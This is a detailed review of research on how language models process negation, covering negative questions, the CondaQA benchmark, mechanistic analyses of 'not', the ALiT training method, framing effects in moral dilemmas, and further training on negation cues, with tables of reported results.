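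Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, solved the scoring problem by having a model read the whole reply. They gave eight recent models short stories about someone's behaviour and asked for a moral judgement. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 5, determined what each full sentence asserted, and they then checked which judgement went with an opening "yes" or "no". In the table, 1 means that "yes" always affirmed the word in the question and "no" always rejected it, and 0 means the reverse.

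| English question | Average over eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Don't you think what he did was wrong? | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Wasn't it correct of him to do that? | 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Do you not agree with what he did? | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

(The questions are lightly reworded, and each row also includes questions with other evaluative words, such as "right" or "oppose".)

After "Wasn't it correct", "yes" nearly always meant "it was correct". After "Do you not agree", "yes" usually meant "I do not agree", which is the literal reading. "Is it not correct that" shares its adjective with the first question and its separate "not" with the second, so these results make the objection to the 33.6 percent plausible but do not settle it.

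Huang and colleagues also show that scoring a reply by its first word can be very misleading. Across six languages, the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones. When the models could answer freely in a sentence, their judgements hardly changed between plain and negative questions, with a typical correlation of 0.94. They advise against scoring the opening word after a negative question.

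### "Don't you agree" and "disagree"

A second matched comparison comes from research on surveys. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" The table, calculated from his counts, shows how often they answered "Yes" to the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Do you agree | Don't you agree | Do you disagree |
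|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 67% | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 42% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 38% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 47% | 57% |

All five models said "Yes" to "Don't you agree" slightly more often than to "Do you agree". This fits the ordinary reading, in which the question invites agreement. If the models took the question literally, the middle column would look like the last one, but for Llama 3.3 it clearly doesn't.

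The prefix has no such ambiguity, but it didn't make the answers consistent. Llama 3.3 agreed with 38 percent of statements, so it should have disagreed with the other 62 percent, but it disagreed with 92 percent. Only GPT-4o's rates of agreement and disagreement add up to close to 100 percent.

Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, regardless of what it means as an answer. His counts for "disagree" don't support this well. He compares how often a model answered "No" to "Do you disagree" with how often it rejected the statement in a neutral version of the question. But answering "No" to "Do you disagree" means accepting the statement. When the answers are counted by meaning, all five models rejected the statement more often when asked whether they disagreed than in the neutral version.

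Older models could also miss a prefix. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) asked models whether sentences about invented athletes were "plausible" or "implausible" and supplied the reasoning steps. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 89 percent on "plausible". On "implausible" it scored 91 percent when the worked examples in the prompt used that word, but 23 percent when they used "plausible". It could handle the prefix, but after examples without one, it usually answered as if the prefix weren't there. Ye and colleagues left out "not" because its scope would have added another difficulty, so their experiment doesn't compare the two forms.

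### CondaQA and its edited passages

In all these experiments the negation is in the question. In CondaQA it is in a passage that the model has to read. The crowd workers who wrote the questions each chose one of ten Wikipedia passages with a negation and edited it in three ways:

- **Paraphrase.** The meaning stays the same. "An uncommon form of the disease" becomes "a rare form".
- **Scope edit.** The negation applies to something else. One passage says that both selling alcohol and transporting it became illegal during the coronavirus outbreak. In the edited version, sales became illegal but transport remained legal.
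- **Affirmative edit.** The negation disappears. An edit of the same passage could say that both remained legal.

The workers then wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implies and answered each one for all four versions. The answer changed in 71 percent of cases after a scope edit and in 78 percent after an affirmative edit, so a model that ignores the edits will often be wrong. Most answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". Five other people checked each test question, and Ravichander and colleagues generally kept it only if at least four agreed on the answer.

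They also report group consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. People reached 82 percent and the best model in 2022 reached 42 percent, though that model answered 73 percent of individual questions correctly. When it answered correctly for the original passage, it also did so for 91 percent of the scope edits that left the answer unchanged, but for only 63 percent of those that changed it.

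Tan and Blanco later divided the test questions by type of cue. The table shows accuracy before any extra training on negation. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned the task from CondaQA's training questions, while the other models answered from a prompt without examples.

| Model | Affixal | Single-word | Multi-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.3% | 57.2% | 52.9% |
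| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 48.4% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48.0% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 56.4% | 60.5% | 67.5% |

Always answering "No", the most common answer, would score about 48 percent on the whole test, and only RoBERTa and the larger Llama model did clearly better. Even their scores should be read with caution. Ravichander and colleagues trained a model on only the questions and negation cues, without the passages, and it scored 57 percent, higher than the 54 percent RoBERTa scored overall with the passages.

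Tan and Blanco infer that models already handle single-word negation fairly well but have more trouble with affixal and multi-word negation. As this predicts, both RoBERTa and the larger Llama model did worse on affixal cues than on single-word ones. But both Llama models did best on multi-word cues, and the larger model's 67.5 percent on them is the highest score in the table.

Tan and Blanco don't give the size of the multi-word group, but the overall scores match the scores by type only if multi-word cues make up about 6 percent of the test, or roughly 400 questions from around 40 passages. With so few passages, a few easy ones could have raised Llama's score, though they did not raise RoBERTa's similarly.

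### Why the two comparisons disagree

Hasan and colleagues found that prefixes were easier for language models than "not", while in CondaQA, RoBERTa and the larger Llama model did worse on affixal cues than on single-word cues. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

In the first test, the model has to reverse its final answer because of a word in the question. In CondaQA, it has to work out the consequences of a negated fact, often using everyday knowledge. One passage says that members of an architect's inner circle "remained actionless" after learning of abuse, and the question is whether they are likely to have talked to him about it. A model can understand "actionless" and still answer wrongly because it misjudges how people behave.

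The two groups also contain different words. "Incorrect" and "invalid" are common adjectives that appear in many contexts, but CondaQA also includes words like "actionless". Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 59.5 percent on the most frequent quarter of CondaQA's cues and 54.6 percent on the rarest quarter. Since many affixal cues are rare words, their rarity, rather than the prefix, may explain some of their disadvantage. The single-word group includes "without" and "deny" as well as "not".

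CondaQA's passages also state the negation, which avoids the ambiguity of answering "yes" to a negative question. That ambiguity may be why models do so much worse on "not" in the first test.

A fairer comparison would change only the form of the negation in the passage. For example, the passage could say that an auditor found a figure "incorrect" or "not correct", and the question could be whether the company can rely on it. The adjectives should range from common to rare, and each prefixed form should mean the same as "not" plus the adjective. "Invalid" qualifies because it means "not valid", but "unhappy" doesn't, because someone who is not happy isn't necessarily unhappy.

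The negation should also affect the answer equally often in both forms. In the SST-2 film reviews, Hossain and colleagues found that 42 percent of negations with separate words were important to the answer, compared with 23 percent of those with affixes. A model that ignored every negation would therefore make fewer mistakes on the examples with affixes and appear to understand them better.

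## Why "not" and "never" fail although they are frequent

Frequency in training text is not enough for models to handle a negation cue well. "Not" is the most common single-word cue, yet recent models often give the same answer to a question with and without it, even when they represent the word internally.

### "Birds cannot fly"

In 2020 two studies, one by Allyson Ettinger and one by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, tested BERT and similar models on pairs of incomplete sentences that differed only in negation. A model would typically complete both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Both studies concluded that the models largely ignored negation, though Ettinger found slightly better results with more natural sentences.

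Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected in *Context Matters* that such sentences lack context. A model that fills in blanks predicts what people write, and people write "birds cannot fly", for instance about ostriches or in a dialogue where someone replies "Of course they can!" People have less reason to write "birds cannot breastfeed", although it is true.

Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore included the context in the test. They had each model complete a sentence such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to". RoBERTa's most likely verb was "draw", with a probability of 0.21. They then added the context that Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw, and had the model complete "However, she does like to". This context makes "draw" wrong, whatever one assumes about printers. In the affirmative version, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so "draw" is a natural answer.

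The best model, a version of RoBERTa further trained on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8 percent of the negated cases and 52 percent of the affirmative ones, so "doesn't" clearly affected its predictions. But its error rate depended on how likely the verb had been initially. The rate was almost 14 percent when the verb had been the model's top prediction and below 3 percent for verbs much further down its list. For the larger BERT model, also further trained, the rates were almost 40 percent and about 2 percent.

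The results for first-choice verbs are more informative, since a model can easily avoid a verb it would hardly ever have used. They also show that the success was fragile. When Gubelmann and Handschuh inserted "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" between the two sentences, the best model's error rate rose to about 30 percent.

### The same answer with and without "not"

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues found the 37 to 71 percent of repeated answers in a much larger test. They took questions from six existing datasets, which cover facts, reasoning about invented worlds, and pictures. They made up to four negated versions of each question, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For "What is the capital of India?", these include "What isn't the capital of India?" and "What is by no means the capital of India?" Almost any city would be a correct answer to these two.

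They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, so a repeated answer cannot result from not knowing the fact. The table converts their figures for changed answers into figures for repeated answers. The last column averages the four datasets without pictures.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer under negation | Same answer, text only |
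|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39.3% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.6% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 32.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 41.9% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 47.2% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 44.8% | 37.4% | 43.5% |

Llama and OLMo accept only text, so their two figures are the same. The picture questions partly account for the low end of the range. On text alone, the models repeated 44 to 71 percent of their answers. The rates differ even more between datasets. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters repeated 22.5 percent of its answers on one set of picture questions, while Llama repeated 86.5 percent on a set of unfinished factual sentences.

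Within the Gemma family, larger models did better. All three were trained to follow instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that, without this training, larger models were sometimes worse with negation than smaller ones.

When a model did change its answer, the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as another city, in 87 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model.

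Yoon and colleagues pool the four negated forms, so their results do not show whether "never" is harder than "not". Many of the "never" questions were also removed before the test. GPT-5.6 Luna, which they used to check the questions, rejected 21,426 of 126,756 for negating something other than the original statement, and 84 percent of the rejected questions contained "never". Since a quarter of all the questions were built with "never", it rejected about 57 percent of that form. The usual reason was that "never" adds a reference to time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" sounds as if a city could be the capital at some times and not at others.

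The objection about context applies to these questions too. Hardly anyone would seriously ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a slip. The checker had instructions to ignore whether a question sounded natural. Yoon and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering.

Two patterns in the errors are harder to explain as helpful corrections. The six models with downloadable weights repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. One would expect the opposite, because someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain knows which city to rule out. BERT had the same weakness with Jessica's favourite verb.

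The models also had favourite answers to negated questions. If a model usually names Paris when asked for a city that is not the capital of a given country, it will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated the answer to the original question more often when it was their favourite, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

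Zhou and colleagues used prompts that leave less room for misunderstanding. One of their 648 pairs is:

- **Affirmative:** An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a
- **Negated:** An animal that is not an amphibian is a

Each version in a pair has its own correct answer, here "frog" and "dog", and the model succeeds if it scores that answer higher than the other. The six models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and had received only pre-training. They were right on 92 to 97 percent of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Typical mistakes include "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

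A second measure, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity, shows that the models were not simply skipping the "not". It starts from the difference between the scores that a model gives to two possible next tokens, a and b, after a prompt P:

Δ(P; a, b) = score of a − score of b

To be accurate on a negated prompt, the model needs a positive value of Δ(negated; dog, frog). To be sensitive, it only needs

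Δ(negated; dog, frog) > Δ(affirmative; dog, frog)

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | Δ(dog, frog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Negated | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The difference rises from −6 to −1, so the model counts as sensitive. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so "frog" is about 400 times as probable as "dog" after the affirmative prompt but less than three times as probable after the negated one. Although "not" has a large effect, the model still answers "frog".

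The scores shifted in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of the pairs. This test is easy to pass because even a tiny shift counts, but a model that ignored "not" would pass only about half the time. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the calculation 500 times with random words in place of the two answers, and the average shift never matched the one for the real answers. When they averaged over several correct and incorrect answers for each prompt, accuracy on the negated prompts was somewhat higher, at 53 to 64 percent, and sensitivity reached 97 to 99 percent.

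Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at different stages of pre-training to find out whether an accuracy near 50 percent on negated prompts meant the model was guessing. Its accuracy dropped steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, and the finished model scored 54 percent. Guessing would not produce such a drop. More likely, the model quickly learned to connect "amphibian" with "frog" and only later learned to let "not" override the connection some of the time.

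A simple shortage of examples does not easily explain this. OLMo 2 must have read "not" very often throughout its training, and it was sensitive to the word early on. Its performance improved somewhat with more text but levelled off far below the 96 percent it reached on affirmative prompts.

### From "not" to the answer

An attention layer consists of many attention heads, each of which determines how much the current token takes from each earlier one. Zhou and colleagues followed the negation through two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the process looks like this:

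1. **"Not" reaches the phrase it negates.** By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the network's values at "amphibian" whether the prompt was negated.
2. **The network combines the two.** Around layer 14, attention heads carry a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers translated these values into words, "not a gas" favoured "solid" and "not in Asia" favoured "America".
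3. **Later layers turn this into particular answers.** For something that is not a gas at room temperature, one component favoured "metal" and "silver".
4. **Other attention heads promote the familiar answer.** From about layer 17, some heads raise the score of "frog", probably because "frog" and "amphibian" so often occur together. Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads.

To test the last step, the researchers switched off the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards. At the end of the prompt, these heads could take information only from the first token, which carries no meaning, and the current token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent for Mistral. All six models reached between 64 and 69 percent on these prompts and lost little accuracy on affirmative ones.

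So the models had computed more correct answers than they output. But even without the late heads, about a third of the answers were wrong, so the shortcuts cause only some of the errors. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because Zhou and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same prompts they report results on.

### Construction and suppression

A network can get from "an animal that is not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of frogs and newts. In construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself favours mammals or birds.

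Zhou and colleagues found signs of both, but construction was more common. They had another language model search the ten words that each of nine middle layers promoted most. In more than 80 percent of prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Among the words that the layers pushed down most, it found one related to the original concept in just over 30 percent of prompts. One of 90 words could fairly easily match by chance, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone.

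Yoon and colleagues describe a process that depends more on suppression. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, "not" first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then the end of the prompt. After that, three changes happen together:

- Heads that look up the original answer pay less attention to "Spain", which makes "Madrid" less likely.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
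- Some neurons, the individual units that process each token after the attention step, promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

These neurons tend to promote the same few answers whatever the original answer was. On this account, the model outputs "Paris" because these neurons promote it, without comparing it with the city it should exclude. According to several psychological studies that Yoon and colleagues cite, people do use the original meaning to work out what a negation rules out.

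The difference between the accounts may come from the prompts. If something is not a gas, it is probably a solid or a liquid, and a network can represent those directly. But the cities that are not the capital of Spain have nothing else in common. A model might construct an alternative when a familiar category is available and otherwise give its default answer. Running both sets of prompts through the same model could test this idea.

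The two teams also explain the failures differently. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model processes the negation correctly but a competing shortcut then overrides it, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction itself is too weak. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it repeated the original answer. The explanations overlap, because a head that keeps looking up "Madrid" after "not" does much the same thing as a shortcut head.

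Yoon and colleagues then strengthened these changes in cases where a model had repeated its answer. They removed the information that selected attention heads took from words like "Spain" and doubled the effect of "not" on 256 neurons. This overturned 42 percent of the repeated answers in Gemma 3 (12B) and between 33 and 46 percent in three other models. Changing the same number of randomly chosen components had much less effect.

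They could not confirm why confident answers are harder to overturn. If stronger support for "Madrid" were the reason, the heads that look it up should contribute more to the original answer in the cases that later fail. These heads did not clearly contribute more in any of the four models, and they contributed less in the smallest Gemma model. The account also fits some models better than others. Removing the average effect of "not" from the end of the prompt restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases in Gemma 3 (12B), but made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 at the layer chosen for comparison.

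Neither study shows how a model processes "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". Yoon and colleagues use four cues that all negate the main statement, and Zhou and colleagues use words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" and name these other forms as a gap. Models may well process these forms differently. In "unhappy", the cue may share a token with the word it negates, in which case no information has to move between tokens. "Nobody" is both the negation and the subject. One could start by comparing "a food that is not cooked" with "an uncooked food" and checking whether the same middle layers favour "salad" in both.

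### Training a stronger correction

Since the correction is often too weak, Yoon and colleagues trained a model to make it stronger, especially where the model is confident. They call the method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token. For each pair of questions, the method takes the change that "not" already causes in the scores and enlarges it:

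target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

If β is 1, the target is what the model already does. The method uses the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other answer beats the original by at least the lead that the top answer had in the question without "not".

For example, suppose the original question gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6, a lead of 4. With "not", the scores are 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". The "not" has lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1. For "Paris" to win by 4,

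(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, so β = 8/3, or about 2.7

The target scores are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 7, the same changes would have put "Paris" ahead by 2, more than the required margin of 1, so β would have stayed at 1.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 (12B) on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and penalised it for changing its answers to ordinary questions. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. The first trains the model on an alternative answer taken from another question, the second lowers the probability of the original answer, and the third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. In the table, variety is 100 percent minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

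| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other datasets | Right kind of answer, PopQA | Variety, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Alternative answers | 96.8% | 86.5% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Lowering the original | 99.9% | 89.4% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

After DPO, the model always changed its answer on PopQA, but more than half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Training on alternative answers kept the type right but left the model giving one stock answer to nearly every question in a category. This worked except when the stock answer was the one to avoid, where the model changed its answer only 18.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent before training. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7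 percent.

For ALiT, Yoon and colleagues report that the trained model changed 40.2 percent of its answers when the original answer was its favourite and 67.1 percent when it was not. These figures conflict with the overall rate of 85 or 97 percent, which should lie between them, so it is unclear how well ALiT handles favourite answers.

ALiT gets its targets from the model's own response to "not". The model already changed its answers in the right direction, so the training examples only had to make the change larger. This is consistent with the high sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues measured, and it differs from adding examples of a missing cue.

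### "Should" and "should not"

The most alarming figures about explicit negation concern moral judgements. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model receives either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and has to agree or disagree.

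Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing the action if it agrees with the first statement or disagrees with the second. The table gives the averages over all dilemmas.

| Models | Endorsement with "should" | Endorsement with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) reached 100 percent with a more complicated wording, similar to "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". That sentence changes more than the negation, so the result is weak evidence of how the models handle "not" itself.

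*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites the 77 and 100 percent figures as the rates at which models endorse prohibited actions. These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower. Two people read 198 of the replies in full. Of the 102 that the simple count treated as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the model's own reasoning opposed the action. A model might answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong, presumably meaning that it disagrees with the robbery. Huang and colleagues found that an opening "yes" or "no" can mislead in the same way when the question is negative.

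Using the human labels, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34 percent of replies to "should" and 26 percent of replies to "should not" really supported the action, so the negation did not increase support. But the small models' decisions contradicted their reasoning in 32 percent of replies, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the commercial models. Anyone who used only the "agree" or "disagree" would often get the model's position backwards.

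The two statements are also contraries, so someone who thinks the repairman may rob the store but doesn't have to would reject both. This matters less in practice, since the readers found that view in only one of the 198 replies.

The models gave opinions about what somebody else should do, and nobody had forbidden them to do anything, so these results do not measure obedience. A model could be inconsistent about the robbery and still reliably follow an instruction such as "Do not delete these files". Elkins and Chun make this point and leave the question of instructions to later work.

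### Reasoning before answering

Most of these results are for answers that models gave without reasoning first. Elkins and Chun also tested Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. For each dilemma, they subtracted the lowest endorsement rate across four wordings from the highest, so 0 means the wording made no difference and 1 means it reversed the judgement completely. Grok averaged 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

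*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, found nearly the same improvement for Grok, from 0.48 to 0.23. Other models improved less, and reasoning sometimes made them less consistent. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 was much more consistent than the ordinary version on dilemmas about war (0.15 compared with 0.58) but much less consistent on legal ones (0.40 compared with 0.05). With two dilemmas per field, such differences could easily be due to chance.

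The companion audit counts "agree" and "disagree" in the same way, but without the human check. Part of Grok's improvement may therefore come from stating its view more clearly rather than from understanding "not" better. The scores also vary between audits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 (perfectly consistent) in the companion audit but 0.18 in the other.

There is less evidence about reasoning on short factual questions. The newest models in the moral audits date from late 2025, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are reported without a reasoning setting. Asking them the questions from Yoon and colleagues with reasoning on and off would show how many of the repeated answers a model can catch.

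## What happens when the training data are changed

If language models mishandle negations because their training text contains too few of them, further training on negations should help, and it should help most with the forms that were scarce. Rezaei and Blanco tested the first prediction in 2025, and Tan and Blanco tested both in 2026. These studies used small models, with 110 million to 3 billion parameters.

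### Predicting a negation in the next sentence

Rezaei and Blanco introduced a training task called next-sentence polarity prediction. A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. The model reads one sentence and predicts whether the sentence after it contains a negation cue. People don't have to label the examples, because a program can search the next sentence for cues. One example is:

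- **Input:** The weather report showed sunny skies.
- **Next sentence, which the model does not see:** But it didn't stay that way.
- **Label:** yes, because the next sentence contains "didn't".

The model gives a probability p that the answer is "yes", and the training program calculates the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". If the model gives the weather example a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gives 0.3, the loss is about 1.2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

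No model can perfectly predict whether a negation will follow a sentence, since most sentences could continue with or without one. When Tan and Blanco trained a simple classifier on a sample of 10,000 sentences, it was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first sentence therefore contains only a little information about whether a negation will follow.

In polarity prediction, the sentence with the cue determines the label but is not part of the model's input. A model trained on examples of "uncomfortable" is given the sentences that come before the word and learns that a negation tends to follow them. It sees "uncomfortable" only if the word happens to occur in an input sentence. This matters for the coverage explanation because the training teaches a model about the situations in which people use negation but does little to increase the number of negative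 words it has seen.

### Adding and removing "not"

In their other task, Rezaei and Blanco did show the model the negation. They took pairs of consecutive sentences and made a false version of each pair by reversing the polarity of the second sentence. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images" in the real pair and by "It displayed some images" in the false one. The model reads each pair and decides whether the second sentence is the real continuation.

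A program reversed the sentences by rule. To negate "I went to the store", it replaces "went" with "did not go". It also changes words such as "some" to "any" and "already" to "yet". The rules handle only "not", "n't" and "never" on the main verb. In a check of 100 sentences, 96 were correct. Rezaei and Blanco had first tried using language models for this step, but the models kept changing other parts of the sentence so that it stayed true. When they prompted Llama 2 to remove the "not" from a sentence about a boiler that is not insulated, its output was that the sentence made no sense.

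The table shows accuracy on CondaQA, the set of questions about negated passages, after each kind of further training. All the models were then trained on CondaQA's own questions.

| Model | No further training | Polarity prediction | Real or reversed continuation | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
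| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

All four models improved, and every improvement was statistically significant. CondaQA has over 200 negation cues and the training data had three, so some of what the models learned must have carried over to other forms of negation. The task in which the model reads the negation worked slightly better for all four.

The improvement depended on training data in which the program both added and removed negations. RoBERTa-base scored 57.3 percent with both kinds of change, 49.8 percent when the program only added negations, and 49.5 percent when it only removed them. Training on only one kind probably let the model answer without considering what the sentence meant. If the program only adds negations, for example, every sentence with a "not" is a false continuation. Negative words in inference datasets cause the same problem when most of them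 appear in contradictions. The sets with only one kind of change were subsets of the full data, so their smaller size may also have lowered the scores.

On inference tests, the benefit was largest for the weakest models. The tests used sentence pairs that Hossain and colleagues had made from three datasets by adding "not" to the main verb. On the pairs from RTE, training with the reversed continuations raised BERT-base from 52.7 to 74.5 percent, the same score as BERTNOT, an earlier method that trained on negated sentences in a different way. RoBERTa-large rose only from 84.7 to 87.2 percent, and its scores on the pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed. Polarity prediction lowered RoBERTa-large's scores on all three sets.

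A model can make fewer errors on negated sentences because it has lost the underlying facts, so researchers should also check affirmative sentences. In another test, Rezaei and Blanco gave models incomplete factual statements with and without "not", and counted an error when a model completed the negated version with the original answer. After training on both tasks, RoBERTa-large's error rate on one of the four sets of statements fell from 14.3 to 0.8 percent, but its share of correct answers to the affirmative versions also fell, from 15.5 to 3.7 percent. Training on polarity prediction alone lowered the error rate to 3.1 percent and reduced correct answers only to 13.8 percent.

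### Equal amounts of three types of cue

Unlike Rezaei and Blanco, Tan and Blanco compared forms of negation, using polarity prediction and their NegCue corpus. They trained one copy of each model on NegCue's affixal examples, one on its single-word examples and one on its multi-word examples. They trained a fourth copy on all three sets combined, about 1.67 million examples.

The table shows accuracy on CondaQA.

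| Model | No further training | Affixal | Single-word | Multi-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 49.6% | 49.9% | 48.4% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48.6% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 58.9% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Of the four training sets, the affixal set gave the best results for four of the five models, and the single-word set gave the worst or tied for worst for all five. RoBERTa gained 13.9 points from affixal training, but the larger Llama model gained only 0.7, which is not statistically significant. The two gains are hard to compare because RoBERTa had also trained on CondaQA's own questions, while Llama answered from a prompt. Tan and Blanco updated only a small set of added parameters in the Llama and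 Qwen models, which takes less computation but may have limited the effect of the training.

Affixal training did not help most on questions about affixal cues, although it should have if affixes are the harder form for models, as Tan and Blanco infer. RoBERTa gained 14.2 points on those questions, 13.5 on questions with single-word cues and 14.8 on questions with multi-word cues. The larger Llama model gained 0.2 points on affixal questions and 1.4 on single-word questions. What the models learned from the affixal set was not specific to affixes.

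Coverage also doesn't easily explain the result of training on all three sets together. The combined set contains every affixal example plus twice as many others, with more distinct cues and contexts, yet every model did worse with it than with the affixal set alone. Tan and Blanco point out that frequent cues such as "not" and "rather than" dominate two thirds of the combined set. That may be why it is less effective, but if so, the proportions of the different kinds of example matter more than the number of each. The models may also not have used all of the additional data, because training stopped early once the loss had levelled off.

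### The other four tests

Tan and Blanco used four more tests of negation:

- **NeQA** has 100 common-sense questions with two possible answers, such as "Crying is not part of" followed by "life" or "love".
- **NevIR** has 1,383 test items about search. A model has to choose which of two nearly identical documents answers a query, where one says, for instance, that a claim "cannot be tested" and the other that it "has been tested".
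- **NMoNLI** has 200 inference questions in which a single "not" reverses the direction of the inference.
- **ScoNe** has 1,200 inference questions that vary the number and scope of the negations.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models.

| Test | Model | No further training | Affixal | Single-word | Multi-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | RoBERTa-large | 42.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
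| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 63.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| NevIR | RoBERTa-large | 73.8 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| NMoNLI | RoBERTa-large | 6.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| ScoNe | RoBERTa-large | 64.4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.4 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 63.8 |

Training on affixal cues was not consistently better than training on the other two types of cue. Across all 16 combinations of model and test, including those with BERT and the smaller Llama model, affixal training was best in six, tied for best in two and was beaten in eight. It made RoBERTa worse on ScoNe.

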